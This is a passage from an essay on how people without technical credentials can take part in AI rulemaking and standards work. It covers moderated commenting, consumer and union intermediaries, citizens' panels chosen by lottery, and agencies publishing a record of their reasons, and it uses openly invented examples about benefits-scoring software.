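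Company leaders came closest in their forecasts, though they also had the most to gain from sounding optimistic. Officials who had dismissed them for that reason would have lost the most accurate forecasts. Believing them on everything, however, would have taught officials little about harm, because a good forecast of test scores doesn't show how many honest claimants a benefits agency will flag, or how many are too many. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on employment so far, so someone who misjudged the technology could still be right about its consequences.

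### Turning experience into usable evidence

If thresholds exclude true claims because people cannot put them in the required form, agencies could help people do so. Moving commenting online made it easier to send comments to American agencies, but Coglianese (2006) found that this made little difference, because the main barriers were difficulty understanding the rules and a lack of interest in taking part.

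Cynthia Farina and her colleagues at Cornell University tried to lower those barriers. On their website, Regulation Room, people could discuss proposals from the US Department of Transportation and later other agencies. The team divided each proposal into topics and explained them in plain language. Trained moderators asked people for reasons, details and examples. The team then summarized the discussion, let participants correct the summary, and submitted it to the agency as a formal comment.

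*Knowledge in the People* (Farina et al., 2012) calls participants' contributions "situated knowledge", meaning facts about a rule's likely effects, gaps and unintended consequences that people know because they live with the problem. For instance, truck drivers discussing electronic records of working hours explained that long waits at loading docks pushed them towards breaking the limits on those hours.

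A moderator could do the same for the claimant. If she wrote, "They treated me like a criminal," the moderator might ask when the payments stopped, when someone first opened her file, and what the helpline staff could see on their screens. Her answers would give officials a sequence of dates they could compare with the agency's records, and she would still not have to propose a clause.

The legal scholar Nina Mendelson argued that agencies should take account of the values people express in mass comments when a rule involves a value judgment. Farina, Newhart and Heidt (2013) replied in *Rulemaking vs. Democracy* that preferences differ in how much information and thought lie behind them, and that officials should give more weight to considered ones. This is also a threshold, but people without credentials can meet it by learning about the issue.

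The moderators' help may also make ordinary people's comments look more like lawyers' comments. That is a drawback if the claimant's anger is part of what officials need to understand, but it matters less if the agency receives her original letter along with the dates.

Regulation Room is good evidence that ordinary people can supply useful facts with some help. It is weaker evidence that the rules improved, because participants chose to take part and nobody could observe how the same rule would have turned out without them. People who took part in negotiated rulemaking, in which interest groups and officials draft a proposal together, reported learning more and getting better rules than people in conventional proceedings did, but they were rating their own work. Goodwin (2026), in *A People-centered, Power-conscious Regulatory Democracy Balancing Distributive Justice and Delivery Efficacy*,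 says that deliberate engagement produces faster and better results, but he is arguing for a reform and does not report a controlled comparison.

Language models now offer cheaper drafting help. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used one to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho proposal to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people he asked to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Today's models could write polished comments for a thousand invented claimants, so good formatting is now much weaker evidence of knowledge or effort. Details that an agency can check, such as a date in its own records, still have some value as evidence.

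### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out whether a threshold improves decisions, researchers need claims they already know to be true or false. They could take 40 factual claims about AI systems that auditors have examined, 20 true and 20 false, and write each as a comment. They would then independently vary whether the comment is a plain letter or follows the official template, whether it includes data, and whether the sender is a claimant or an engineer. The data for a false claim would have to be something a mistaken commenter might send, such as a survey of ten people.

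Sixty officials, who would know that they were taking part in an exercise, could each read all 40 claims, with a random version of each. They would decide which claims they would act on. Because chance would determine the version, money and personal contacts could not explain the differences. The results might look like this:

| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Difference |
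|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letter | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Official template | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Plain letter with data | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

In this invented result, data help officials tell true claims from false ones, while the template only makes comments more influential. An agency that saw these numbers should keep asking for data and stop rewarding the template. Sixty officials would make 2,400 judgments, enough to detect a change of about 11 points in the difference between true and false claims if the judgments were independent. Otherwise, the smallest detectable change would be somewhat larger.

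Officials may behave differently when they know they are in an exercise, so researchers should also test real consultations. An agency could invite people and small groups to register in advance, then offer free drafting help to half of them by lottery. Suppose 1,200 register, and 15 percent of those offered help obtain a change in the text, compared with 10 percent of the others. The offer then raised the success rate by 5 percentage points. If only half of those offered help used it, and the offer made no difference to the rest, the help itself raised the success rate of those who used it by about 10 points. A year or two after the rule takes effect, auditors could check whether changes prompted by assisted comments had reduced errors, such as honest claimants losing their payments.

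This design would work for technical facts and experiential knowledge, but not for value inputs, because no auditor can establish that payments should continue until a person has read the file. Researchers could still include value inputs and record what officials do with them. If officials mark "nobody should lose their income before someone has heard them" as unsupported by evidence, they are applying a test for facts to a value judgment.

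## Ways to include people without technical credentials

Officials can use what a benefits claimant knows even if she can't write like an engineer. An organisation with technical staff can turn her experience into comments on a draft. Officials can put value questions to a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery, or ask an elected body to settle them before engineers start. They can also publish what they did with her argument and why.

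### Translating experience into technical comments

In 2025 the consumer body ANEC set up an AI task force that does this kind of translation, recruiting nine consumer experts from eight countries with money from the European AI & Society Fund. They met in Brussels in April, trained in AI standardisation, talked to staff from the AI Office, and then followed JTC 21's work at national and European level. The national work matters because ANEC has no vote, but a Bulgarian consumer expert who joins the Bulgarian committee can help decide how Bulgaria votes on a clause.

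ANEC also intended its fundamental rights checklist, presented that October, to help civil society groups comment at the public enquiry. Standards bodies could go further and ask the editors of a draft to explain it in person. A claimants' union could then ask where the draft requires a caseworker to open the file, and if no clause does, the editor could tell the union which one to amend. This might take an editor a day, but a working group that receives more than 1,300 comments on one draft would probably save time if more of them addressed the right clause.

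Taking part continuously takes much more time. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) draws on interviews with a small number of people involved in European standards. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented the trade union confederation ETUC, said each standard took him two to ten hours a month. Standards usually take two to five years, so at that rate one person needs 48 to 600 hours per standard. ETUC spreads the work by emailing documents to national unions, which lets Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress comment when she has time.

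Taking part in standards work can produce only small changes to the text. ETUC's suggestions on one 60-page standard ended up in a single footnote, and ANEC once worked on a standard for six years and changed one line. David Filip, who led international work on trustworthy AI, said that even industry experts are lucky to get one to three lines into a final text. Still, one line can justify 600 hours of work if it keeps an agency from stopping payments before anyone has read the file.

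A more worrying case concerns the maximum surface temperature of household appliances. ANEC lost the argument even though it had collected evidence from burns hospitals that the existing limits were unsafe, the kind of evidence needed to set thresholds. According to Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, industry representatives preferred to write existing practice into the standard, and she believed this was because of the cost of better materials.

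People without technical credentials seem to have more influence while a group is still deciding what to cover. Ansgar Koene chaired a group that wrote a standard on algorithmic bias for the engineers' association IEEE. He said that participants without computer science backgrounds had prompted two annexes, one on cultural differences in bias and one on how different countries' laws treat it.

Intermediaries can also lose touch with the people they speak for. Civil society representatives told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they had to attend nearly every meeting to keep their credibility. Someone who does this for five years learns the jargon, gets to know the vendors' engineers and may start to propose only what the committee is likely to accept. Few people outside it will correct them. Giovannini once asked a coalition of fifteen organisations that work on AI policy how to reword vague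 requirements in the AI Act, and got no reply.

A funder could reduce this risk by paying intermediaries to show their proposals to the people affected. ANEC's expert might accept a log entry as proof that a caseworker reviewed the file. Ten claimants might point out that a caseworker can click "reviewed" in four seconds, and ask for a phone call before payments stop. Paying ten claimants €50 per meeting for two evening meetings a year would cost €1,000, plus travel and staff time. The intermediary could attach the claimants' words to its comment, including any disagreement with its proposal.

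### Panels that members join by lottery

A mini-public is a small group that organisers choose by lottery to reflect the population. Its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Some organisers call it a citizens' assembly or citizens' panel. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) explains that organisers usually invite a random sample of people and then draw lots among those who accept.

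A lottery selects panel members without regard to credentials. It also makes the panel hard for campaigns to capture, because they cannot choose its members. It doesn't remove self-selection, though. If 10,000 invitations bring 300 acceptances, organisers can match the final members to the population by age or region, but the 97 percent who declined may trust government less than those who accepted.

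Connected by Data, which campaigns for public participation in decisions about data, convened the UK's People's Panel on AI during the Bletchley summit of November 2023. According to Tennison and Davies in *Let's give people power over AI*, the Sortition Foundation selected 11 people to reflect the country's mix of age, gender, ethnicity, region, deprivation and familiarity with AI. Over four days they attended public events around the summit, questioned experts and tried AI tools.

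The panel's members had mostly been afraid of AI at the start. They became more hopeful once they had seen its limits, for instance that ChatGPT could not tell them that day's weather. Some of their seven recommendations were broad, such as training to help people work alongside AI. A more specific one would have developers keep something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would protect their intellectual property but which they would have to share when things went wrong.

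Connected by Data (2024) says the panel understood the issues quickly and at relatively little cost, though it is evaluating its own project. The panel also asked to continue, so that the public would keep a voice as AI changed. Tennison and Davies report no government commitment in response.

The Belgian government organised a larger panel in 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty randomly selected Belgians met in Brussels on three weekends. According to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, their nine key messages called for a responsible approach to AI that serves everyone's interests. Panel members also saw something of a gap between citizens' concerns and the AI Act, as the Belgian EU Presidency's *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* acknowledged. But negotiators had agreed on the Act eleven weeks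 before the panel first met, so its members could no longer close that gap.

One member hoped that the panel's work would lead to "concrete actions", according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*. The government offered the panel's messages as inspiration for the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, but it will be difficult to check whether they lead to any action. The government had asked the panel for broad visions, not recommendations, and EU leaders could agree with a vision without doing anything in particular. The organisers compared members' attitudes to AI before and after the panel, according to Missions Publiques, the consultancy that helped to run it, but this measures the panel's effect on its members, not on policy.

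For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), Petit and Oleart attended every session of the Belgian panel and of an earlier European Commission panel on virtual worlds.

| Panel | Members | Days each | Result | What officials did with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 | 4 | Seven recommendations | Heard a presentation, along with people from industry, universities and civil society |
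| Commission panel on virtual worlds, 2023 | 150 | 9 | 23 recommendations | Cited some in a policy paper, largely to support the Commission's own arguments |
| Belgian panel on AI, 2024 | 60 | 6 | Nine key messages | Offered them as inspiration for the EU's agenda |

Open consultations reach far more people than panels but require less from each person. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro report that the two consultations before the 2025 Paris summit drew more than 11,000 contributions from around the world. If each took ten minutes, they took about 1,830 hours in total, or 229 working days, compared with 360 days for the panel of 60 Belgians. The Paris consultations were more likely to turn up an argument that no member of a small panel would think of, but the panel could show what people thought after hearing the other side.

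Organisers can combine citizens' panels with wider public input. Members of a 2024 German panel on disinformation worked with contributions from thousands of people online, according to *From Clicks to Consensus*. In French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva surveyed residents before a citizens' assembly met for four full days, as the center's 2025 report explains. The center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that people used AI heavily despite serious worries about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy.

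The claimant would probably not be on any of these panels. If 2 percent of the population claims her benefit, a random panel of 11 has about a 20 percent chance of including at least one claimant (1 − 0.98¹¹), and a panel of 60 has about a 70 percent chance. For a rule on benefits software, organisers could reserve half the places for claimants. They should keep the other half for people who don't claim, because taxpayers also lose money when the software misses fraud.

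### When participation is decoration

Petit and Oleart argue that both EU panels were "citizenwashing", meaning that officials used them to create the appearance of public support for existing policies. The Commission asked the panel on virtual worlds how to develop "desirable and fair" ones, but not whether to develop them at all. The organisers showed a promotional video from the carmaker Renault without offering a critical view. In the last working session, one participant was still asking what the metaverse was. Only one of the 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies.

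The two researchers could not observe what the same 150 people would have recommended if they had been asked a more open question and heard more critical speakers. They also accept that a panel may simply agree with existing policy. But they documented choices that pushed the panel in one direction, and organisers could easily have avoided each one. Davies, who co-organised the UK panel, reports a similar challenge in *Participatory Governance of AI*, his note on a 2025 meeting of practitioners. Someone there asked whether participation is genuine when organisers already assume that AI is the solution.

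AI companies that consult the public face the same doubt, because they set the agenda. DemNext reports in *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* that some companies' processes also filtered out people who knew nothing about AI. This brings back the credentials test that a lottery is supposed to remove.

One option is to make citizens' panels independent. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, separate from both AI companies and national governments, on how fast to develop the most advanced AI. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include Connected by Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants citizens' deliberation to be part of international AI governance and is developing a toolkit for community assemblies. Independence keeps officials from shaping the question to get the answer they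 want, but it also means that no official has promised to act on the result.

The body that will make the decision should commission the panel and promise a written reply by a fixed date, but someone else should word the question and choose the speakers. For the benefits software, the question might be whether agencies should score claimants at all and, if so, on what conditions.

Panels seem to have more influence when a particular body is writing a particular document. Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute reports that in 2023 the UK's data protection regulator took account of evidence from the institute's Citizens' Biometrics Council when it developed guidance on biometric data. She doesn't say which passages changed, so even this example would be easier to assess if the regulator had published its reasons.

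### Settling value questions before engineers start

Some engineers on JTC 21 wanted somebody else to answer questions about values. Koene, who also represented the British standards body there, told the Ada Lovelace Institute that the working groups "dance around" phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because members feel they have no right to set society's norms. Filip said that a committee can work out how to reduce the number of workers killed by machinery, but not how much intrusion into workers' privacy is acceptable to prevent an injury.

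James Davenport, another British representative, gave the example of software that shortlists job applicants. No British or EU law specifies whether a shortlist should contain equal numbers of men and women or match the proportions who applied. If 70 men and 30 women apply and the employer wants ten names, the first rule puts five women on the list and the second puts three. The program has to produce a list, so the vendor will choose the rule if legislators don't.

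Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, propose a "twin track" to deal with this problem, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The standards bodies would keep the standards meant mainly to make products work together or to guarantee minimum health and safety. The Commission would oversee the rest through common specifications, technical rules that it adopts itself and that work like harmonised standards in law. This second track would cover cases where other people's interests conflict directly with the provider's, or where the need to protect those people is politically contested.

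Under this proposal, engineers could still settle the file format in which benefits software records its decisions, but the Commission would choose the measure of bias. Sorting whole standards would be harder, because one document on accuracy can contain both kinds of question. Yeung and Shaw accept that somebody has to work out the criteria and procedures. When JTC 21 was about to miss its August 2025 deadline, they suggested that the Commission step in, but legislators postponed the high-risk rules instead.

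A specification from the Commission is not automatically more democratic. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that the national representatives who vote on such measures usually come from trade and economy ministries. It suggested that the Commission consult civil society more widely than the standards bodies do, work with organisations that engage the public, and take comments through its "Have your say" website. The claimant would again have to fill in an online form, but the Commission could use it to ask her when an agency should be allowed to stop someone's payments, rather than which clause she wants to amend.

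The institute's 2023 options also included a benchmarking institute to decide what level of risk or accuracy is acceptable. Koene thought it could answer the more political questions that JTC 21 left open. If measurement experts ran it, however, they would have no more right than the committee to make those choices. The remaining options, such as EU funding for more kinds of societal groups, grants for individual experts and a central support hub, would help people take part in drafting, but the drafters would still decide the value questions.

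Filip raised a practical objection to settling values first. Standards writers normally define a quality such as robustness and then develop ways to measure it, and it makes sense for a law to set a threshold only after that. A parliament that limited wrongful flags to 1 percent of honest claimants without knowing what the software could do might demand the impossible, or far less than vendors could easily achieve.

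Legislators could avoid this by deciding in two stages. They would first state which errors matter and who should not have to bear them. Engineers would then report which results are achievable, such as catching 900 frauds with 4,950 wrongful flags or 600 frauds with 990 wrongful flags, and the legislators would choose. This keeps Christiano's division between aims and means, but lets people revise their aims once they see the trade-offs.

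The extra stage need not cause much delay. The Belgian panel took eight weeks from its first session to its last, while more than three years passed between the Commission's request for the high-risk standards and the first one taking legal effect. Recruiting members and experts would add some months, but that work could overlap with early drafting. Officials would have to issue urgent rules, such as a response to a newly discovered danger, before the public discussion, and then hold the discussion before making those rules permanent.

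Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, start from the problem that outsiders often cannot see when a technical choice involves values. They want "political visibility", so that people know which political questions designers are settling. Their example is the US Census Bureau, which planned to protect privacy by adding random errors to its statistics. It published the data that different versions of the method would produce, so people could see the effect of each choice. A benefits agency could do the same by running its software on last year's claims at three different cut-offs and publishing the errors that each produced.

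Mulligan and Bamberger also describe rules from President Biden's budget office, which in March 2024 told federal agencies to consult affected communities about the design and use of AI that affects people's rights. Agencies had to notify people of adverse decisions and let them appeal to a human. Officials had to assess each use of the software as well as the software itself, so an assessment could have covered both the claimant's score and her caseworker. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rules ten months later, which left little time to measure their effect. Mulligan worked in the White House during part of this period, so she is partly assessing her colleagues' work.

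Another of their cases comes closest to a public debate about values held before technical rules are written. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, asked whether the government should restrict the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Earlier discussion had focused on weapons and cyberattacks, and the consultation added competition and research. The agency recommended monitoring the risks because it had too little evidence to justify restrictions. Anyone could comment, but few people outside the field would have known what model weights were.

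### A duty to explain

Officials seldom tell people what happened to their comments. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited the public to comment on AI. None of the three governments made a special effort to reach a diverse range of people, and policymakers did not respond to the concerns people raised. The study recommends, among other steps, holding regular online town halls and responding to what people say.

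In May 2026 California opened its online discussion programme, Engaged California, to all residents and asked them about AI. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the strongest support was for holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The governor's office says the results will help guide policy. One participant suggested testing models for bias before release, but will not know whether the idea influenced a law unless officials explain it.

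Officials could keep a record of reasons that lists each distinct argument once, however many people sent it, and states what they changed in response. If they rejected an argument, they would have to give a reason that others could dispute, not just say that they had noted the concern.

Here is an invented record for a rule on benefits software. The regulator received 1,000 submissions, 600 of them identical letters from one campaign. The record names the deputy director who made the decisions and gives the date, twelve months after the rule takes effect, when she will review them.

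| Argument | Who made it | What the regulator did | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody should lose payments before a person has read the file | 640 people, including the 600 campaign letters, and two unions | Required the software to withhold any recommendation to stop payments until a caseworker has recorded a review | A review takes about 20 minutes, and the regulator considers months without income far worse than that delay |
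| Wrongly flagging an honest person is worse than missing a fraud | A claimants' union and three charities | Required the higher of two cut-offs | Per 100,000 claims, it spares 3,960 honest people and misses 300 more frauds, and the regulator considers 13 wrongful flags worse than one missed fraud |
| Agencies should be able to stop payments at once when a score is above 0.95 | Two vendors | Made no change | Even if the scores are accurate, up to one in 20 of these claimants is honest, and the vendors did not explain why those people should bear the cost |
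| Agencies should not score claimants at all | 31 people | Made no change, and sent the argument to the parliamentary committee on welfare | The law allows scoring, and only parliament can change the law |
| The software flags honest single parents more often than other honest people | One welfare adviser | Asked agencies for error counts by group before deciding | Agency records can show whether this is true |

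The claimant can find her argument in the first row and see that it changed the rule. The vendors had to justify their value judgment just as the claimants did. A union that thinks 13 wrongful flags is a poor benchmark can now challenge that number without understanding the software.

The record also limits what a campaign can achieve by volume. Officials report the 600 letters because they show that many people cared enough to send one, but the letters share a single row, and their argument still needs a good reason behind it. The welfare adviser also gets a row, even though nobody else made her point.

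The full record takes little time to produce. If 1,000 submissions contain 40 distinct arguments and officials spend an hour on each argument, the record takes 40 hours, about a quarter of the time needed to read the submissions, and fills about eight pages.

Even if a law required officials to give reasons, they could write empty ones. American judges seldom fault agencies for ignoring a community's experience, so the law would have to mention input about values explicitly.

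The people who took part could also check the record themselves. Camden Council in London brought together about 20 residents to develop a charter on how it uses data. A year later it held another residents' panel to assess the charter's usability and how it had been applied, according to Icarus' *Citizen's Jury evaluation*. A regulator could invite claimants back after a year, give them the record and the latest error counts, and ask whether caseworkers now read the files before payments stop.
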